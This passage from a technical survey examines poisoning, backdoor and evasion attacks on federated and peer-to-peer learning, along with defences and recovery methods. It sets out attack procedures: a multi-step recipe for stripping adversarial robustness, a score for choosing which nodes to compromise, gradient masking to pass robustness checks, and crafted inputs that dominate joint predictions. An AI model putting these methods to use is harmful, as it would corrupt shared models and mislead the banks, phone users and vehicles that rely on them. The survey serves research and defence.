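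*Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) automates this kind of rollback. Clients test each new global model on their own data and report the loss. If the results worsen beyond a threshold, the server discards the model and returns to the last approved one. In the paper's experiments, training sometimes failed to recover on its own from a severe attack, even after several clean rounds. This approach suits untargeted poisoning but would miss a backdoor, which would not raise the reported losses. Malicious clients could also report false losses.

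If the server knows which clients are malicious, it can exclude them and retrain from the beginning. This requires no stored updates, but the remaining clients have to repeat all their work. Romandini and colleagues note that users must also wait for the new model, since the old one is unsafe to use. If the clients are phones, many of the original ones may no longer be available.

A server with its own clean data could instead keep training the poisoned model on that data. Cao and colleagues needed about 1,000 clean examples of handwritten digits for this to work as well as their own method, and it worked much worse when the server's mix of digits differed from the clients'.

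### Reconstructing the training

FedRecover, Cao and colleagues' method, repeats training without the malicious clients but avoids most of the computation that retraining would require from the others. The server must have stored every global model and every client's update from the original training. It can't reuse the honest clients' updates unchanged, because those clients calculated them for the poisoned models. When Cao and colleagues tried this, the resulting model did little better than guessing.

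Instead, the server estimates what each client would have sent. For one parameter, the estimate is

new gradient ≈ old gradient + h · (new parameter − old parameter)

where h is the curvature of that client's loss. For example, suppose a client reported a gradient of 0.5 when the parameter was 2, and h is 0.4. If the parameter is now 1.5, the estimated gradient is 0.5 + 0.4 × (1.5 − 2) = 0.3.

The server estimates the curvature from rounds in which it has both the old gradient and a newly calculated one. Errors can build up, so clients calculate real updates in the first 20 rounds, in every tenth round after that, and in the last five. They also do so whenever an estimate looks abnormally large. Excluding those extra updates, clients calculate updates in about 222 of 2,000 rounds, 89% fewer than if they did so in every round.

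In one test on handwritten digits, 40 of 100 clients were malicious and their backdoor worked every time. FedRecover reduced its success rate to 1% and left the model with a 7% error rate on ordinary images. Full retraining did equally well, but FedRecover required 88% less computation and communication from clients.

This method needs a lot of storage. Cao and colleagues needed up to 200 GB in their experiments, and they estimate about 100 TB for a million clients that each spend 100 rounds training a small image network. The same calculation gives over 1,000 TB for the add-on with 3.4 million parameters from the language-model experiments. The server would need less storage for phones that take part only once, but it would probably also have too little history to estimate their updates.

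Stored updates could also expose private data if someone later broke into the server. *PDLRecover* (2025) addresses this by having clients jointly reconstruct the model without revealing their individual updates, but it still needs historical data.

FedRecover can tolerate some errors in identifying malicious clients. Against an untargeted attack, it was usually about as accurate as full retraining, even when the server missed up to half of the malicious clients or wrongly flagged up to half of the honest ones. The exception was when the server used FedAvg and missed at least 40% of the malicious clients. But undetected malicious clients can also poison the retrained model, so matching its accuracy does not guarantee that the recovered model is free of poisoning.

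### Removing the culprits' influence

Federated unlearning removes a client's influence without retraining the model from scratch. The most direct way is to subtract everything the client contributed. *FedTrident* (2026), a defence for models that classify road conditions, does this by keeping a running total of each client's updates, which takes far less storage than keeping every update.

Subtracting the attacker's contribution from the model ignores how honest clients reacted to the attack. Suppose the attacker lowered a parameter by 2 in total, and honest clients then raised it by 1.5 to compensate. Subtracting the attacker's contribution raises it by another 2, which leaves it 1.5 too high. Further honest training would have to correct this.

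Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery*, average each culprit's last ten updates to estimate the direction in which it was pushing the model. The server uses a small clean dataset to make this direction as harmful as possible, then moves the model the opposite way for up to ten rounds while honest clients continue training. (The printed formula has the wrong sign and would push the model further in the harmful direction.)

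In a test on handwritten digits with 20 clients, six of them malicious, the method, FAUN, cut the backdoor's success rate from 99.8% to 0.5%. Ordinary accuracy was 97.3%, compared with 97.8% after full retraining. FAUN took 124 seconds and retraining took 406. FedRecover took 744 seconds, presumably because it reduces the clients' work by giving the server more, and it reached only 90.4% accuracy in this test.

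FedUP, the method of Romandini and colleagues, needs only the clients' models from the latest round. The server averages the honest and malicious clients' models separately, then finds the large parameters that differ most between the two averages. It sets these to zero in the honest average, and the honest clients repair any loss of accuracy. In tests on CIFAR-10 with 5 to 20 clients, this reduced backdoor success from 73–93% to 2–5%. Recovery took one to three rounds, compared with 23 to 56 for retraining, and ordinary accuracy fell by at most two points.

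The toy classifier suggests a weakness in FedUP. Once the third parameter reaches −10, the attacker can stop changing it, and honest clients don't change it either. Both averages then contain −10, so FedUP would detect no difference and leave the backdoor in place. In the experiments, the attackers were still active when the server removed them.

Wrongly accusing an honest client did little harm in these tests. The model recovered within two to five rounds, with accuracy at most two points lower. But an attacker might try to disrupt training by triggering unlearning repeatedly, so Romandini and colleagues limit how often it can run. *BadFU* (2025) shows that a malicious client can also use an unlearning request to harm the model.

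Some unlearning methods are unsuitable for removing an attacker's influence because they need the departing client's help. In *Federated Unlearning Made Practical* (2025), a client that wants to be forgotten sends one more update, which the system applies in reverse. An honest client leaving for privacy reasons would probably cooperate, but an attacker could refuse or send something else.

### When the server cannot see individual updates

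Secure aggregation, which shows the server only the combined update, gets in the way of most of these repairs.

| Method | What the server must have kept | What it must know | Needs individual updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Earlier global models | When the attack began | No |
| Retraining | Nothing | The culprits | No |
| FedRecover | All global models and clients' updates | The culprits | Yes |
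| *FedTrident* | A running total for each client | The culprits | Yes |
| FAUN | Recent updates and a small clean dataset | The culprits | Yes |
| FedUP | Clients' models from the latest round | The culprits | Yes |

FAUN uses only the culprits' updates, but the server has to keep every client's recent updates because it doesn't know which clients will turn out to be culprits. Retraining works with secure aggregation if the server already knows which clients to exclude, but the server normally needs individual updates to find out. If the toy model's third parameter suddenly falls, the combined update shows the fall but not which of the ten clients caused it. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that deployed systems did not use detection defences for this reason.

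Encryption can be compatible with unlearning if the client cooperates. In *EFU* (2025), clients encrypt their updates so that the server can't tell whether a client is learning or unlearning. This prevents the server from ignoring an honest client's request to unlearn, but the client has to do the unlearning itself, so the method doesn't help against an attacker.

If the server records who took part in each round, it may still be able to narrow down the suspects by looking for clients whose participation is repeatedly followed by a drop in accuracy. Severi and colleagues' network attacker used similar reasoning to find the clients that contributed most to a class, without reading their updates. But tracking accuracy would not expose a backdoor with an unknown trigger, and it requires clients to take part many times, which phones rarely do.

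## Can poisoning make every client easier to fool at inference?

An attacker who takes part in training can corrupt the global model so that later evasion attacks work better. Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues described two ways to do this in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019). A targeted attack could make the model vulnerable to a particular kind of adversarial example, and an untargeted one could undo adversarial training, a defence in which clients train on correctly labelled adversarial examples. They called research on combining poisoning with evasion "more speculative and unexplored" and listed it as an open problem.

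In a federation without this defence, the attacker has little to gain, because PGD already fools an ordinary model almost every time.

### Undoing adversarial training

The team that first measured internal evasion later studied the second option in *Adversarial Robustness Unhardening via Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*. In this attack, ARU for short, malicious clients try to make the global model as bad as possible on adversarial examples while keeping it good on ordinary inputs:

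maximise over w: the average of [ max ℓ(w; x + δ, y) over all allowed distortions δ ]

provided that the average of ℓ(w; x, y) is at most H

Adversarial training minimises the same quantity that the attackers maximise. The limit H on the ordinary loss keeps other clients from noticing.

A toy classifier shows how an attacker can achieve both goals at once. Suppose every input in class A is (1, 0.1) and every input in class B is (−1, −0.1). Adversarial training has produced the model w = (1, 0), which ignores the weak second feature, and the attacker replaces it with (1, 10). Both models classify every ordinary input correctly. Subtracting 0.2 from each coordinate of (1, 0.1) gives (0.8, −0.1). The original model scores this input 0.8 and still classifies it as A, but the poisoned model scores it 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 and classifies it as B.

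In the paper's first experiment, clients trained a model adversarially, then one malicious client used model replacement to swap in a model trained with ordinary FedAvg. The table shows accuracy on ordinary inputs, then on adversarial ones.

| Dataset | FedAvg, undefended | Adversarial training | After ARU |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.3% / 0.6% | 80.5% / 42.7% | 85.0% / 0.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 38.9% / 0.7% | 41.5% / 10.6% | 38.9% / 0.4% |
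| CelebA | 80.1% / 0.0% | 80.9% / 51.6% | 82.2% / 0.1% |
| Fake news | 78.2% / 5.0% | 72.8% / 38.0% | 78.6% / 5.6% |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training had lowered the model's ordinary accuracy by almost five points. The attack removed both the protection and this drop, so ordinary accuracy rose.

This experiment mainly confirms that model replacement works, because the attacker already had a finished non-robust model. A real client would not have one, since the server in such a federation sends out only adversarially trained models. Kim, Li and colleagues concede this and describe how a small group of the 40 CIFAR-10 clients could make one:

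1. The malicious clients take the current global model and train it further among themselves.
2. For five rounds, they distort half of their images with PGD and label each distorted image with the wrong class that the model gives it. The model then forgets its robustness.
3. For another five rounds, they train only on undistorted images, to restore ordinary accuracy.
4. They use model replacement to pass the result to all clients.

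Even one to five clients could remove the model's robustness this way. With so few clients, the model had lower ordinary accuracy because it overfitted their few images, so adding more malicious clients mainly helps to hide the attack. The procedure worked less well on fake news, so the attackers trained a new model from scratch. Three of the 20 clients had enough data to do this.

Attackers may not need model replacement. In tests with centralised training, *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (2021) reduced accuracy under attack to 1.7% or less by poisoning only the training data. But accuracy without an attack was only about 56%, which an operator would be more likely to notice.

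Honest clients can repair this kind of damage more easily than they can remove a backdoor. In the toy model, a client that continues adversarial training will generate the input (0.8, −0.1) and label it A, which pushes the second parameter back down from 10. An attacker would therefore do best to poison the model shortly before training ends, or to keep poisoning it.

### Does robust aggregation stop it?

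Robust aggregation stopped the single-round attack. Adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at 42.3% when the server used a trimmed mean and 41.6% when it used the median.

The malicious clients then spread the attack over several rounds. This is possible because models part of the way between the robust and the non-robust one are partly robust, so the attackers can wear the protection down gradually. They also scaled down their updates to make them less conspicuous. The table shows adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 20 rounds. (The second column assumes that all 40 clients take part in every round.)

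| Malicious clients (of 40) | Values trimmed at each end | Trimmed mean | Hybrid defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1.1% | 7.8% |
| 5 | 4 | 12.0% | 22.5% |
| 10 | 4 | 1.0% | 8.1% |
| 10 | 8 | 12.1% | 23.7% |

Ordinary accuracy stayed between 78% and 83% throughout. Every row has more malicious clients than values trimmed at each end, so some malicious values always get through. The results show what happens when the server underestimates the number of attackers, but give little evidence about a trimmed mean that trims enough values.

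The median lost only a little robustness unless more than half of the clients were malicious. Kim, Li and colleagues still prefer the trimmed mean because they consider the median bad for privacy. That reason is doubtful, since a server also has to see individual values to compute the trimmed mean.

The hybrid defence uses the median only for the five of the model's 21 layers that differ most between robust and non-robust models. Replacing these layers in the robust model with those from the undefended one reduced adversarial accuracy from 42.7% to 8.3%. But at its best, the hybrid kept only slightly more than half of the original protection.

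Robust aggregation can also weaken adversarial training when nobody is attacking. In one test, only 15 of the 40 clients had enough computing power to make adversarial examples, so honest updates differed more from one another. The final model was 14% less robust with the trimmed mean and 20% less robust with the median than when all clients made the same proportion of adversarial examples.

### Can the server notice?

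A server that monitors only ordinary accuracy will miss the attack, and on CIFAR-10 that accuracy would even improve. The server could instead test each new model with PGD, if it has suitable data, but malicious clients can get around that test too.

Zizzo and colleagues demonstrated this in 2020, before the work on ARU. They adversarially trained a model to recognise handwritten digits, with 24 malicious clients out of 51 and a server that used Krum, which keeps only one client's update. The poisoned model still had 82% accuracy under PGD, the same as without poisoning, but a slightly modified evasion attack reduced its accuracy to 0.3%. Accuracy on unmodified images fell from 97% to 88%, so the damage was not completely hidden.

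This trick, called gradient masking, works because PGD uses the gradient of the loss to find a harmful distortion and fails if the gradient disappears. Suppose the attacker multiplies the weak toy model (1, 10) by 100. Every label stays the same, but the input (1, 0.1) now scores 200, and the gradient of its loss is −w/(1 + e²⁰⁰). This rounds to zero in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so PGD doesn't change the input. Anyone who knows the trick can divide the scores by 100 before calculating the gradient, and will then find (0.8, −0.1) as before.

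A stricter test is certification, which proves that no distortion within a set limit can change a prediction. *Certified Federated Adversarial Training* (Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues, 2021) compared an honest digit model with one that used gradient masking. The researchers could certify correct predictions for 91% of test images with the honest model and for none with the masked one, even though the masked model had slightly higher accuracy under PGD (95% versus 92%).

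The distortion limit was smaller for certification (0.1) than for PGD (0.25), because even the honest model's predictions could not be certified at 0.25. Certification is also slow, so the check covered only 1,000 digits, or 100 images for CIFAR-10. An attacker who knows which images the server checks can try to build a model that passes on those images but is weak on all others. On CIFAR-10, this attempt did not produce a working model.

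The attackers in this study got past median aggregation by waiting for a round in which they controlled most of the selected clients. They controlled 175 of 500 clients, and the server selected five per round, so this happened in almost one round in four. If they had controlled 1% of a large federation, it would have happened about once in 100,000 rounds.

### Which clients get wrong answers?

ARU makes every client more vulnerable, but a client gets additional wrong answers only if someone sends it distorted inputs.

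If an attacker sends ten distorted photos to each of four clients in the CIFAR-10 federation, about six of the ten fool each client before ARU, and practically all do afterwards. The other 36 clients hold the same weakened model but receive no distorted photos, and their accuracy rises from 80.5% to 85%. By these figures, a client makes fewer mistakes after the attack than before if less than about 10% of its inputs are adversarial. The attack can still be harmful if the few additional mistakes are serious, such as letting fraudulent payments through.

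A backdoor with an artificial trigger also requires someone to alter the victim's input, but only people who know the trigger can use it. ARU helps anyone who can run an evasion attack, including people with no connection to the malicious clients. These attackers can also aim for a different wrong label each time, though the ARU experiments tested only attacks where any wrong label counts as success.

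Attackers can also tailor the model and the distorted input to each other. Pang, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, studied this for single models outside federated learning. Changing only the input may require a visible distortion, and changing only the model may cause errors on other inputs. If the attacker changes both, each change can be smaller. In a test on skin lesion images, the model's confidence in the attacker's chosen diagnosis was about 25% after a limited change to the input, about 40% after a limited change to the model, and more than 80% after both. In a federation, every client would receive the altered model, but most of the errors would occur on inputs the attacker had prepared.

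### Distorted inputs as training data

Malicious clients can also poison the model by training on adversarial examples they have made. *How Potent are Evasion Attacks for Poisoning Federated Learning-Based Signal Classifiers?* (Wang, Sahay and Brinton, 2023) tested this with ten devices learning to distinguish ten types of radio signal. From round 25, three malicious devices distorted all their training signals with a single gradient step but kept the correct labels. They then trained normally and did not inflate their updates.

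When all devices had similar data, accuracy on ordinary signals fell by more than 31 percentage points. Random noise of the same power lowered it by about 14 points, and wrong labels by about 5. A single malicious device using the distorted signals lowered it by 11 points.

This is surprising, because adversarial training also uses correctly labelled adversarial examples. The size of the distortions probably explains the difference. By Wang and colleagues' own figures, the distortions had about 65% of the power of the signal and more than six times the power of the background noise, although they call them imperceptible. In the earlier toy classifier with w = (1, −1), a distortion of 1 per coordinate turns the class A input (3, 2) into (2, 3), an ordinary class B input. Training on it with the label A has the same effect as training on a wrong label.

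Unlike ARU, this attack causes errors on ordinary inputs, so nobody has to send distorted signals to the victims. The attack did less damage when each device had only three of the ten signal types, lowering average accuracy by 17 points instead of 31. Wang and colleagues explain that malicious devices can damage the model only on the types they have, so clients that receive other types may be largely unaffected.

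The attack also weakens as the federation grows. When all devices held similar data, four malicious devices lowered accuracy by over 30 points in a federation of 10 devices but by only 10 points in one of 25.

### When clients learn from the inputs they receive

If clients train on inputs they receive in use, an attacker may be able to poison the model without controlling any client. With a federated spam filter, it could happen like this:

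1. A spammer words a message so that one client's filter accepts it.
2. The user ignores the message, and the system stores it as legitimate mail.
3. The client follows the normal training procedure and learns from the wrong label.
4. The server averages the client's update into the global model, and other clients' filters become slightly more likely to accept similar messages.

The attack fails if the user reports the message as spam. The danger is greatest in systems that use the model's own predictions as labels, because every successful evasion then automatically produces a wrong label.

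A spam message in one client's mailbox would have almost no effect on the global model. But if the spammer reaches every client and the message makes up 1% of each client's training data, it makes up 1% of the federation's data, however many clients there are. Robust aggregation might not help, because the message would influence most updates and none would stand out.

Intrusion detection systems that learn from network traffic face a similar risk. *Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection System* (2021) describes an attack by Nguyen, Rieger, Miettinen and Sadeghi that gradually creates a backdoor by adding small amounts of malicious traffic to the training data.

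Iftee, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *FedPoisonTTP*, measured how far such damage spreads when clients adapt their models to unlabelled inputs during use and share the updates. One adaptation method, Tent, adjusts each client's model to be more confident in its predictions. Five of the ten clients were malicious and distorted half of their inputs. The table shows accuracy on inputs that the malicious clients had not distorted, drawn from CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, two sets of artificially degraded photographs.

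| Dataset and sharing | All clients, no attack | Honest clients, attack | Malicious clients, attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, no sharing | 81.1% | 81.0% | 74.3% |
| CIFAR-10-C, FedAvg | 81.2% | 78.0% | 75.4% |
| CIFAR-100-C, no sharing | 68.6% | 67.2% | 52.9% |
| CIFAR-100-C, FedAvg | 68.1% | 55.2% | 56.1% |

Without sharing, the clients that received distorted inputs suffered nearly all the damage. With FedAvg, honest clients lost 3 points on CIFAR-10-C and 13 on CIFAR-100-C, even though none of their inputs were distorted. On CIFAR-100-C, they were slightly worse off than the malicious clients.

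The small drop for honest clients without sharing on CIFAR-100-C probably comes from comparing averages over different groups of clients, not from the attack, since a model that did not adapt showed a similar difference. With a second adaptation method, CoTTA, honest clients lost 4.5 points on CIFAR-100-C without sharing. The attack should not be able to cause this drop either, so the 15-point effect reported for the attack with FedAvg may be too high.

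The attackers in these tests controlled half the clients and used the global models they received to design their distortions. A spammer without access to the model would have to find effective inputs by guessing or by using a substitute model, but could send them to far more clients.

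## Who is affected when there is no central server, or when clients predict together?

Peer-to-peer learning has no server, and clients average their models only with their neighbours, so poison spreads more slowly and unevenly than it does through a server. In vertical federated learning, and among vehicles that share what their sensors detect, clients rely on one another's data to make predictions, so a single distorted input can mislead several clients.

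### Poison on a line of five clients

Suppose five clients form a line, in which each can exchange models only with the clients next to it. In every round, each client replaces its parameters with the plain average of its own and its neighbours' parameters. Clients 1 and 5 therefore average two models, and the others average three. An attacker raises one of client 1's parameters by 1 and then does nothing more. If local training does not correct the error, it spreads like this:

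| Round | Client 1 | Client 2 | Client 3 | Client 4 | Client 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Eventually | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The error first reaches client 5 in the fourth round, when it is 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/54. Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso (2022) calculate the same figure for a line of five clients in *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning*. They point out that one client's influence on another shrinks exponentially with the number of clients between them.

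As averaging continues after the error first arrives, every client ends up with the same error of 2/13, or about 0.15. The 2 is the number of models that client 1 averages, and the 13 is the total for all five clients (2 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 2). If the attacker starts at client 3 instead, the error reaches everyone in two rounds and settles at 3/13, or about 0.23. With a server and equal weights, every client would have an error of 0.2 after one round. Compared with a server, a peer-to-peer network can therefore weaken or strengthen an attack, depending on where the attacker is.

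In the toy classifier with a backdoor, client 1 starts with the parameters (1, −1, −10) and the others with (1, −1, 0). With the trigger, the input (3, 2) scores 1 plus the third parameter, so a client misclassifies it once that client has more than a tenth of client 1's original error. After four rounds, clients 1, 2 and 3 misclassify the input. Client 4 starts to do so in round eight and client 5 in round ten. The number of affected clients therefore depends on when training stops.

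A real attacker would probably keep poisoning the model. *Adversarial Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2025) assumes that compromised clients always ignore their neighbours' models. If client 1 on the line does this and sends the same poisoned parameter every round, client 5 has more than half of the error after 20 rounds, and all five clients eventually have the full error. As with a server, honest training would not correct the toy model's backdoor.

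### More influence over fewer clients

A compromised client has more influence over its neighbours than it would have over a server's average. In one network that Pasquini and colleagues tested, each of the 36 clients had four neighbours. Every neighbour gave a compromised client's model a weight of 1/5, compared with 1/36 if a server had averaged all the models. The attacker can also send each neighbour a different model.

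Some attackers can set a neighbour's model to any value they choose. A peer-to-peer attacker who is connected to all of the victim's neighbours receives their models directly and can calculate the message that cancels them out, whereas an attacker attempting model replacement through a server has to guess what the honest clients will send. On the line, client 2 can control client 1's model in this way. If client 1's own parameter is 1 and the attacker wants it to become −1, client 2 sends −3, because the average of 1 and −3 is −1.

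The attack works best if the attacker sends their message last, though the researchers got comparable results using models from the previous round. Their study is mainly about privacy, so they used the attack to reconstruct victims' training images, but they note that the same attack could plant a backdoor or ruin the victim's model. Many peer-to-peer systems let clients choose their own neighbours, which would help an attacker get into the right position.

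### Which clients would an attacker choose?

With a server, it makes little difference which of several similar clients the attacker controls. In *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning*, Syros, Yar and colleagues (2023) tested how much the choice matters without a server. They connected 60 clients that were learning to recognise handwritten digits and compromised three of them. These three added a trigger to half of their training images and multiplied their updates by ten.

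When the models had reached an accuracy of 90% to 93%, the backdoor generally worked about twice as often if the attacker chose well-connected clients instead of random ones. By the time accuracy reached 97%, it worked nearly every time whichever clients the attacker controlled. In this experiment, the attacker's choice of clients mostly affected how quickly the backdoor spread. An attacker who could see only 20% of the network ended with a success rate of 98% instead of 99%.

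Syros and colleagues also compared three kinds of network and found that the most vulnerable was a scale-free network, in which a few clients, called hubs, have very many connections. They attribute this to the hubs, but clients in that network also had more neighbours on average (19, compared with 12 and 5.5 in the other two), which may explain at least part of the difference.

Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, avoided this problem by giving all their networks an average of four to five connections per client. They also developed a score for choosing which clients to compromise:

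score = (1/h) · Σ Wᵗ(i, k)

Here h is the number of honest clients, and Wᵗ(i, k) is the share of compromised client k's model that reaches honest client i over exactly t rounds of averaging. The sum runs over all honest clients, all compromised clients and all rounds. On the line of five clients, over two rounds, client 1 scores 0.18 and client 3 scores 0.36. The attacker can calculate the score from a map of the network without training anything, then swap clients in and out of the compromised set until no single swap improves the score.

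In the experiments, 50 clients trained for 30 rounds to recognise handwritten digits. Five of them were compromised and poisoned a fifth of their data, but did not inflate their updates. The table shows how often the backdoor worked, averaged over the honest clients.

| Network | Random clients | Clients with most connections | Clients chosen by score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight groups joined in a ring | 39% | 37% | 44% |
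| Tight groups with more links between them | 41% | 39% | 45% |
| A few hubs (scale-free) | 20% | 50% | 60% |
| Loose communities | 27% | 56% | 65% |
| Core and periphery | 17% | 50% | 61% |
| Links only between nearby clients | 32% | 29% | 49% |

Hubs make a network vulnerable only if the attacker can compromise them. The scale-free network was one of the safest when the attacker controlled five random clients, but one of the most exposed when the attacker could choose which clients to control. The exact figures are uncertain because each is an average of only five runs, and some varied by ten points or more.

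Position mattered less for untargeted poisoning. Accuracy fell by 13 to 20 percentage points with random clients and by about 21 with clients chosen by score. One likely reason is that the untargeted attack added a very large error to the model, which could still do damage after several rounds of averaging. Gabrielli and Tolomei found that a backdoor on a ring survives only a few steps from its source.

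### Defences without a server

The choice of compromised clients can also make a defence look better than it is. In BALANCE, a defence for peer-to-peer learning, each client accepts a neighbour's model only if it is close enough to the client's own. Gabrielli and Tolomei reused the original test setup of 20 clients, four of them compromised. A backdoor worked 39% of the time on a randomly connected network and 16% on a ring. When they changed only which four clients were compromised, the rates rose to 99.8% and 82%.

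BALANCE sometimes made the backdoor more successful than plain averaging did. The researchers suggest that its filter can give more relative influence to malicious models that stay just within the limit. The attacker in their experiments knew the whole network, which never changed during training, so these results are closer to a worst case than to a typical attack.

Peer-to-peer clients have one advantage over a server because each can trust its own update. Syros and colleagues used this in a defence that limits a neighbour's update to a length of 0.1 and the client's own update to a length of 1. With six of 60 clients compromised, the backdoor did not work at all after 200 rounds, and accuracy on ordinary images was 96%. A trimmed mean that removed the highest and lowest value had no effect on the attack. A single limit of 0.25 for all updates reduced the backdoor's success to 40% but made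 the models much less accurate. A client that limits its neighbours' updates to 0.1 also learns less from them, which may matter more when clients have little data of their own.

Evasion spreads no further than it does with a server, because each peer-to-peer client still predicts with its own copy of the model.

### One client's input in a joint prediction

In vertical federated learning, a bank might know a customer's income while a payments company knows the same customer's spending, so the two predict together. Each client uses its own part of the model to turn its features into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A coordinator combines the embeddings, calculates the prediction and sends it back to the clients.

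The toy classifier can work this way if client 1 holds x₁ and client 2 holds x₂. For a person with the features (3, 2), the score is 3 − 2 = 1 and both clients receive the answer A. If client 2 reports 4 instead of 2, the score is 3 − 4 = −1 and both receive B. Client 1 gets the wrong answer even though its data and its part of the model are unchanged, because the prediction also depends on what client 2 reports.

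An attacker may be able to make the other client's data irrelevant. If x₁ is always between 0 and 5, client 2 can report 6 for everyone and the answer will always be B. *ADI* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) calls such an input an adversarial dominating input. It suggests money as one possible motive, since members of such a federation are often paid according to how much their data contributes to each prediction, and a member that dominates the result would collect nearly all of the payment.

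The experiments used two clients and several datasets. For handwritten digits, one client had the left half of each image and the other had the right. For credit records, the attacker had 13 features and the other client had 10. An attacker's input counted as dominating if it produced the attacker's chosen label for at least 95% of the other client's inputs.

The attacker could not read the other client's part of the model, so a few accomplices posed as ordinary customers and gave that client records the attacker had prepared. The attacker used the resulting predictions to work out how the model responds. For the digits, 20 such records were enough. The table shows what share of the attacker's inputs dominated the result. A distortion counts as small if it stays within the normal variation of each feature.

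| Data | No distortion | Small distortion | Any distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit records | 25% | 54% | 99% |
| Vehicle outlines | 0.9% | 87% | 96% |
| Handwritten digits | 0.9% | 34% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.6% | 91% | 98% |
| Photos with text labels | 0% | 40% | 45% |

The figures for credit records overstate the attack's effect, because a quarter of the inputs dominated the result without any distortion, so the model gave the same answer whatever the other client contributed. On the other datasets, inputs rarely did this until the attacker changed them. Using small distortions, attackers who had no accomplices and knew only the range of the other client's data still succeeded with 16% of the digits and 69% of the CIFAR-10 images.

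Ordinary adversarial examples rarely dominated the result. They did so 3% of the time on average when the attacker could read the whole model, compared with 59% for inputs designed to dominate. This is expected, since an ordinary adversarial example only has to fool the model when combined with one particular input from the other client, which is enough for a fraudster who wants a single loan.

Adversarial training hardly helped, reducing the attacker's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 98.9% to 97.9%. Retraining the model on dominating inputs that the researchers had already found worked better, neutralising 94% of those inputs for CIFAR-10 and 64% for digits, but Pang and colleagues doubt that it would stop new ones. Retraining works by giving the other clients more influence, which one of them could later use for its own attack.

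### Altering messages on the way to the server

An attacker may not need to control any client. *Constructing Adversarial Examples for Vertical Federated Learning* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who intercepts messages between the clients and the server and alters the embeddings of a few clients, normally two. The attacker doesn't know the model or the other clients' embeddings, but sees the predictions the server returns.

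Some clients' data affects the prediction more than others', so the attacker must first find out which ones to target. If the attacker targets two of seven clients, there are 21 possible pairs. Yao and colleagues treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem. The attacker tries different pairs, records how often each attack succeeds, and gradually drops pairs whose best results fall short of the leading pair's average. In a test on pictures of clothes, where each client had one strip of every picture, the attacker settled on clients 1 and 7 after about 140 rounds.

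Across six datasets with six to ten clients, attacks that aimed for a particular wrong label succeeded between 38% and 99% of the time. Attacks using the best pair of clients did much better than those using other pairs, so an experiment with a fixed or random pair could underestimate the danger. Attacks took more queries when the data was divided among more clients, since each client then had fewer features.

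The attacker could submit up to 2,000 queries about each test input. The paper justifies repeated queries because messages can get lost, but few systems would lose enough messages to need thousands of attempts. A bank that received 2,000 requests about one loan applicant would have good reason to investigate. The attacker also has to be able to read and change the messages, which properly encrypted and authenticated connections should prevent. A dishonest client would not need to intercept anything, because it could alter its own embedding before sending it.

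The most effective of the three defences tested was a network that learned what normal embeddings look like and moved unusual ones closer to normal. In one set of tests with small distortions, it reduced the success of untargeted attacks by 35% to 72%, while the other two defences made little difference.

More recent work on vertical systems also focuses on attackers who behave honestly during training. *VTarbel* (2025) describes an attack in which one compromised client tries to force a chosen label despite the system's anomaly checks on embeddings. If the system detects an anomaly, it rejects the prediction and informs all participants. This prevents a wrong answer, but an attacker who only wants to disrupt the service could trigger rejections on purpose.

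*On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* (2025) considers a company that pays another for data and wants to check the embeddings it receives. If the company finds that the supplier tampered with them, it can stop the joint predictions and reclaim its money. The company has to check as many results as it can without delaying predictions, so an attacker who tampers only occasionally may be harder to catch.

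*Is the Trigger Essential?* (2026) calls its attack a "triggerless backdoor", although the attacker follows the rules throughout training and only sends malicious embeddings at inference. Under the definitions used for horizontal federated learning, this is evasion, since the attacker never corrupts the model. Inspecting training updates would therefore reveal nothing wrong, and restoring an earlier version of the model would not stop the attack, though the term "backdoor" can suggest both defences.

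As with other evasion attacks, joint predictions return to normal when the attacker stops. But each wrong prediction can affect every client that relies on it, so one distorted input could affect all four companies in a four-company vertical federation.

### Vehicles that share what they see

In collaborative perception, vehicles or robots share sensor data so that each can detect things outside its own view. For example, if a parked lorry hides a pedestrian from one car, another car across the street might detect the pedestrian. The vehicles or robots may send raw measurements, a list of detected objects, or feature maps, which are the internal values that a neural network calculates from an image or a laser scan.

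A false message can mislead the receiving vehicle even when its model and sensors work correctly. *CP-uniGuard* (2025) describes how a malicious vehicle can send altered feature maps, or an attacker can change an honest vehicle's feature maps in transit. As in vertical federated learning, the condition that a client predicts from its own input alone does not hold. The attack can work whether or not the vehicles trained their models together. If the sender broadcasts the message, it may mislead every vehicle in range that uses it.

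*On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) presents attacks that send false data in real time and could make vehicles brake hard or increase the risk of a collision. It also presents a defence in which honest vehicles work together to expose inconsistent data. In simulations, this defence detected 91.5% of attacks and raised a false alarm in 3% of cases without an attack.

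Whether a false alarm rate of 3% is acceptable depends on how common attacks are. If the same rates applied to 10,000 exchanges, ten of them malicious, the defence would catch about nine attacks and raise about 300 false alarms. Each false alarm means ignoring an honest message, which may do little harm on an empty road but could be dangerous if the message is about a pedestrian the car's sensors can't detect.

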